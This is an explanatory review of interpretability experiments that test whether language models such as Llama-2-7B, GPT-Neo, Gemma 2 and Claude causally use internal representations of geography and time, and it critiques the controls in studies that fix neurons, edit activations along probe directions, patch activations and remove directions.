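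The experiment shows that the neuron can influence the predicted decade. It doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the neuron, since the value it was fixed at may lie outside its usual range. The nine other neurons help rule out that any neuron would have the same effect. But most neurons in a layer have little to do with either dates or digits, so this comparison doesn't rule out that L19.3610 just favours certain digits. Asking which of two films came out first would test this, because the answer is a title rather than a year.

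### Silencing space and time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark also set neurons to zero, one at a time, while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles about places and about contemporary art and entertainment. For two space neurons and two time neurons, they list the ten contexts in which next-token loss rose most.

| Neuron | The ten worst-affected contexts | Largest rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| L20.7573 (space) | All about climate, such as the code for a tropical climate | 2.107 |
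| L20.7423 (space) | Nearly all about Europe, and in five the next word is "Europe" | 1.971 |
| L18.9387 (time) | Nine about songs and albums, many from 1991 to 1993 | 2.254 |
| L19.3610 (time) | Mostly titles of songs and albums, and two digits of a year | 1.082 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, a rise of 2.107 means this probability fell to about an eighth of its original value, and a rise of 1.082 means it fell to about a third.

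L19.3610 changed the predicted decade in the earlier experiment, but only two of its ten worst contexts required the model to predict a digit of a year. In most of the others, the model had to name a song or album, and knowing the period narrows the candidates. This suggests that the model uses information about time even when the next word is not a date.

However, for any neuron, some ten contexts will show the largest rise in loss when it is silenced, and these often share a theme. Gurnee and Tegmark don't report the average rise in loss or the effect of silencing comparison neurons, so the lists don't show how much silencing raises loss on unrelated text. The articles also came from subjects where place and time matter. A better test would measure the average rise in loss on text about geography and on text about, say, arithmetic. It would fix each neuron at its average value as well as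 at zero, because zero may be an unusual value for it.

### Moving an activation along a probe's direction

A linear probe reads latitude from an activation $a$ as $\hat{y} = w^{\top}a + b$. To make it read a different latitude $y^*$, a researcher can add a multiple of the probe's weights:

$$a' = a + \frac{y^* - \hat{y}}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

This is the smallest change that gives the new reading. Moving Cairo from 30 to 70 degrees north makes the numerator 40. If the model then answers that Cairo is further north than Rome, its later layers are sensitive to something along that direction. Two control edits, a move of the same length in a random direction and a move that shifts Cairo south, should not produce the same answer.

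Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, used a gradual version of this method on two small language models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). At each step, they computed how the probe's error would change with each entry of the activation, then changed the activation to reduce the error. They also changed it to increase the error. One of their error measures was distance over the Earth's surface, which treats 180 degrees east and west as the same line and so avoids the longitude problem that Davis pointed out in Gurnee and Tegmark's map.

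Chen and colleagues trained their probes on activations averaged over all tokens of the prompt "The latitude and longitude of [city] is". Completing this prompt requires coordinates, so the directions the probes learned might not work as well for a city in a letter-counting prompt.

In the first test, a separate classifier predicted a city's country from the last layer's activations. Editing an earlier layer of GPT-Neo to reduce the probe's error raised the classifier's accuracy, editing it to increase the error lowered the accuracy, and adding random noise made no difference. Moving Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and China, but not by enough to change its answer. This is weak evidence that GPT-Neo uses location, because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a change made halfway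 through can persist to the end even if no layer in between uses it.

The second test measured the model's own output. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-Neo prompts that named a city and its region and ended in "is located in the country of". They changed the layer 12 activation at the last token of the city's name in 80 steps. They report changes in accuracy. Increasing the error brought both kinds of accuracy to nearly zero, so the starting values must have been close to the drops in the table.

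| Measure | Before | Change after reducing the probe's error | Change after increasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct country is the top prediction | about 50% | +0.18 points | −49.6 points |
| Correct country is among the top five | about 70% | +0.35 points | −69.8 points |
| Model's score for the correct country, before conversion to a probability | not given | +0.012 | −9.25 |

The gains are tiny but consistent. Over 100 repetitions with different random seeds, top-prediction accuracy rose by 0.19 points on average. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was already performing close to its best, so better coordinates could not help much.

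The method itself may also explain the imbalance. Suppose that the probe is linear, the error measure is its squared error, and each step towards the true coordinates removes 5% of the remaining error. After 80 steps, the error is

$$0.95^{80} \approx 0.017$$

times its original size, and the activation has almost stopped moving. Steps in the other direction add 5% each time, which gives

$$1.05^{80} \approx 50$$

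A latitude reading that began 10 degrees too far north would end up about 500 degrees too far north. No place on Earth has such a latitude, and the activation would probably be unlike any the model normally produces. A change that large could ruin predictions on any subject. The actual distortion could have been smaller, because Chen and colleagues may have used a different step size and distance over the globe has an upper limit. But for this test they don't report a control that moves the activation equally far in a random direction. The collapse in accuracy is therefore as consistent with general disruption as with the loss of spatial information.

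The paper leaves for future work the question of what would happen if someone altered the spatial representation during a task that doesn't rely on geography.

### Copying an activation from another prompt

The third method, activation patching, usually takes three runs. The researcher runs a "clean" prompt and saves the model's activations, then runs a "corrupted" prompt that differs in some respect. In the third run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one set of activations with those saved from the clean run. If the output moves towards the clean output, the copied activations contain information that affects the answer.

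De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, applied this method to Gemma 2 2B. Their clean prompts said that a place in the United Kingdom is "located near the city of", and the corrupted prompts replaced "near" with one of 20 distances from five to a thousand miles. They used 249 places with more than 50,000 people, and copied the outputs of the MLPs in five consecutive layers at a time. They measured the effect as

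$$E = D(\text{clean}, \text{corrupted}) - D(\text{clean}, \text{patched})$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of next-word probabilities differ. A positive $E$ means that copying made the output more like the one for "near".

The effect was strong in the first layers at the end of the stated number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles". At the words "miles from", it was weaker and spread over more layers. It was generally stronger for longer distances, but weaker for "a hundred miles" and "a thousand miles". De Sabbata and colleagues suggest that these two phrases already produced outputs closer to those for "near". Since $E$ can't exceed $D(\text{clean}, \text{corrupted})$, some of the difference between short and long distances could have the same cause. Dividing $E$ by this maximum would make the distances comparable.

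Both prompts use the same place name, so the experiment changes a stated relation but not the stored location of the place. The comparison is also uneven, because "near" is one token and the distances are at least two. De Sabbata and colleagues call the results preliminary.

Testing stored location would require copying from one city to another, which raises a different problem. Copying the activation at "Oslo" into a prompt about Cairo moves the city north, but it also copies the spelling, the country and everything else that the activation contains. The model might then count four letters in "Cairo", and this would have nothing to do with latitude. Paris is a better choice because its name also has five letters. A more precise method is to copy only the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction. With $w$ rescaled to length 1, this gives

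$$a' = a_{\text{Cairo}} + \big(w^{\top}(a_{\text{Paris}} - a_{\text{Cairo}})\big)\,w$$

The new reading is then one that the model produces for a real city, which avoids latitudes of 500 degrees.

### Removing a direction during spatial and logical tasks

A few interventions do compare different kinds of task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested models trained on both images and text, but gave them only text. They took the difference between a model's average representation of text and its average representation of images, and treated it as a direction $v$. They then removed some or all of each activation's component along $v$, much as amnesic probing does for grammatical properties. They summarized the results as

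$$DD = \Delta_{\text{control}} - \Delta_{\text{spatial}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in accuracy on one kind of task. A positive value means that the removal did more harm to the spatial task.

In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task about following directions and raised it by 5.6 points on a task about true-or-false logical expressions, so $DD$ was 33.2. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. However, removing a random direction usually changes an activation much less, because little of the activation's length lies along it. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter control over the first eight layers, scaling the random removals to match the real one in size. $DD$ was 15.2 for the real direction and averaged −1.9 for the 20 scaled random directions.

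These are careful controls, but the accuracies are puzzling. The navigation task asks whether a series of moves ends at the starting point. A model that had lost all spatial information but still answered yes or no would be right about half the time. Chameleon-7B started at 42% and fell to about 14%, and another model, Emu3, fell from 41.6% to zero. The removal must have made the models give invalid answers or err systematically. It may have disrupted how they answer this kind of question rather than how they track position.

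The pattern also varies between models. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the removal lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 89.3% to 4.0% but raised accuracy on the navigation task by 39 points. In BAGEL, it lowered scores by 53.6 points on school mathematics and 25.2 points on a test of logical reasoning. Zhang and colleagues count this as non-selective damage.

They also ran a separate test with Chameleon-7B. Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered the navigation score by 13.2 points, and adding it back at layer 6 recovered 8.0 of them. But adding random directions as a control recovered 6.8 points on average, so the recovery is poor evidence that this direction in particular matters.

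### When the best readout is not the direction that matters

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on the navigation problems alone. In all ten models, a probe on the full activation classified whether the path ended ahead of or behind the starting point with 83% to 90% accuracy. Always guessing the more common answer would score 67%. The direction whose removal harmed navigation predicted this only weakly, usually not clearly better than random directions.

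How well a direction distinguished navigation problems from logic problems was also a poor guide to its causal effect in these models. In BAGEL's pathway for understanding images, one direction distinguished the two with 73% accuracy, but removing it did not selectively harm navigation. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction with a strong causal effect distinguished them with only 54% accuracy. Random directions averaged 82.5%, because the two tasks use such different words that almost any direction separates them.

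The probes may have detected something simpler than a position. In eight of the ten models, the score for ahead or behind was highest at what Zhang and colleagues call the embedding layer, at or near the start of the network, where the model has done little processing of the moves. A rough tally of direction words could produce such a score, so the result is weaker evidence that the models encode a position but fail to use it.

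If moving the activation for Cairo along the probe's latitude direction left all answers unchanged, the model might still be using latitude through another direction. Researchers should confirm that the move changes answers on a task that depends on latitude before interpreting a lack of effect on letter counting.

### Adding new cities to a learned map

A researcher can also change what a model learns about the world instead of altering its activations. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on questions about 5,075 real cities. The training text identified each city only by a code such as "c_1234" and never gave its coordinates. The questions came from seven geometric tasks whose answers were computed from those coordinates, such as finding the distance between two cities, finding the angle formed by three, or determining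 whether two line segments cross.

For most of the tasks, linear probes could recover coordinates from a model trained on that task alone, but the arrangement of the cities in the activations depended heavily on the task. Models trained on two or three tasks had arrangements more similar to one another, even when they had no task in common. In a model trained on all seven, plotting the cities along the main directions of variation in the activations produced a recognizable world map without a probe.

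Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and trained the seven-task model further on examples that included them. Learning about Atlantis through the angle task also improved the model's answers about Atlantis on the other tasks. After learning through the distance task, the model could use the new cities only to answer questions about distance. When Park trained on two tasks together, combinations that included distance tended to do worse than training on the better of the two tasks alone.

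A probe trained on 4,000 of the original cities and applied unchanged to Atlantis located the new cities fairly well in models that had learned them without the distance task. In models that had learned them with the distance task, the probe's errors were nearly ten times as large. A model trained on Atlantis from the beginning placed its cities as accurately as any others, so the position of Atlantis in the middle of an ocean did not cause the errors.

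A model can therefore have a clear map of the cities it already knows and still learn new ones in a form the map doesn't include. When it answers a question about distance, it may not be using the map that the probe recovers. Park describes the findings as correlational and didn't alter activations to test which form the answers depend on. All seven tasks require location, so the study can't show what happens to the map during an unrelated task.

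### Information that a model can report

Information that can be decoded from a model can differ in how the model can use it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, distinguishes the information that a model can put into words and use flexibly from the much larger amount that it processes automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, illustrates the difference with a person who is aware of planning to go shopping but not of constantly adjusting their posture.

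The study looks for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, it computes how a small change to the activation at token $t$ affects the final layer's activation at that token and every later one, $t'$, and averages over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

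Combining $J_\ell$ with the step that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation's "J-space" component is the part that a few of these directions, typically no more than 25, can account for. It usually makes up less than a tenth of the activations' variance.

To test what the J-space component of a representation does, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a country or an animal, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced either the J-space component of the chosen item's representation or the remainder with the same part of another item's representation, scaling the two changes to the same size. The J-space component held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the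 remainder.

Some of this follows from the method, which selects directions by their effect on words. The 5% is more informative because it means most of what distinguishes one concept from another in the activations has little influence on what the model reports. A probe can draw on the whole activation, so a good score doesn't show which part the information came from. A probe could decode Cairo's latitude while the model counts letters, even if that information lies almost entirely in the part the model can't readily report.

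In another experiment, the researchers put one of two questions before the same passage. The model had to either predict the next word, which required following the passage's tense or grammar, or name that property. The word "past" or "adjective" appeared among the top J-space readings only when the model had to name the property, though its next-word predictions also respected it. The model therefore used the information in both cases, but held it in a reportable form only when it had to name the property.

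This is one of the few experiments in which the text after the question is identical and only the task changes. But the method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so measuring a continuous quantity such as latitude would still require a regression probe.

In another result from the study, a concept seemed to affect the model's output strongly only when the task called for it. After the researchers added the direction for "lightning" throughout a user's message, the model reported "lightning" when it reached the point of naming an injected thought. The change didn't make it produce the word earlier in its reply, even though the concept was available throughout.

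### Telling selective use from general disruption

The table shows what each study changed and whether it included a task that did not need the information.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Task during the change | Was there an unrelated task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark, fixing a neuron | A time neuron | Completing the year of a work | No |
| Gurnee and Tegmark, silencing neurons | Space and time neurons | Predicting Wikipedia text about places and art | Some passages may qualify, but only the worst contexts are listed |
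| Chen and colleagues | The spatial code at a city's name | Naming its country | No |
| De Sabbata and colleagues | A stated distance | Naming a city at that distance | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | A direction between text and images | Navigation, logic and mathematics | Yes, but the direction does not encode a place or date |
| Park | The cities in the training data | Geometric questions | No |
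| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | A concept, such as a sport | Naming an item or an injected thought | Partly, since the concept was present before the model had to report it |

Without an unrelated task for comparison, a drop in accuracy has two possible explanations. Suppose that changing the latitude encoded in the model's activation for Cairo lowers accuracy on questions about which city is further north from 90% to 55%. The model may have used the latitude, or the change may have damaged the activation so badly that the model can no longer answer any questions about Cairo. If accuracy on an unrelated task, such as letter counting, stays at 89% after the same change, the damage is specific to questions about location. If it falls to 50%, general disruption is the more likely explanation.

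The comparison also needs a control that moves the activation the same distance in a random direction. Letter counting might be harder to disrupt than comparing cities, in which case any damage to the activation would look selective. If the random move leaves both tasks at 89%, the 35-point drop on the north–south questions is due to the direction of the original move, not its size.

If an edit to a model's spatial representations lowers its letter-counting accuracy, the edit may have disrupted the model, or the model may be using location information that it should ignore. The pattern of errors helps to distinguish these explanations. If shifting cities' represented locations north made the model count too many letters and shifting them south made it count too few, the count would depend on latitude. If both shifts produced the same scattered errors, there would be good reason to suspect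 disruption.

Such an experiment must first show that a frozen probe can still decode latitude after the letter-counting instruction. If the probe fails, moving the activation along the probe's direction could have no effect, and the model would appear not to use latitude only because the researcher had changed the wrong part of the activation.
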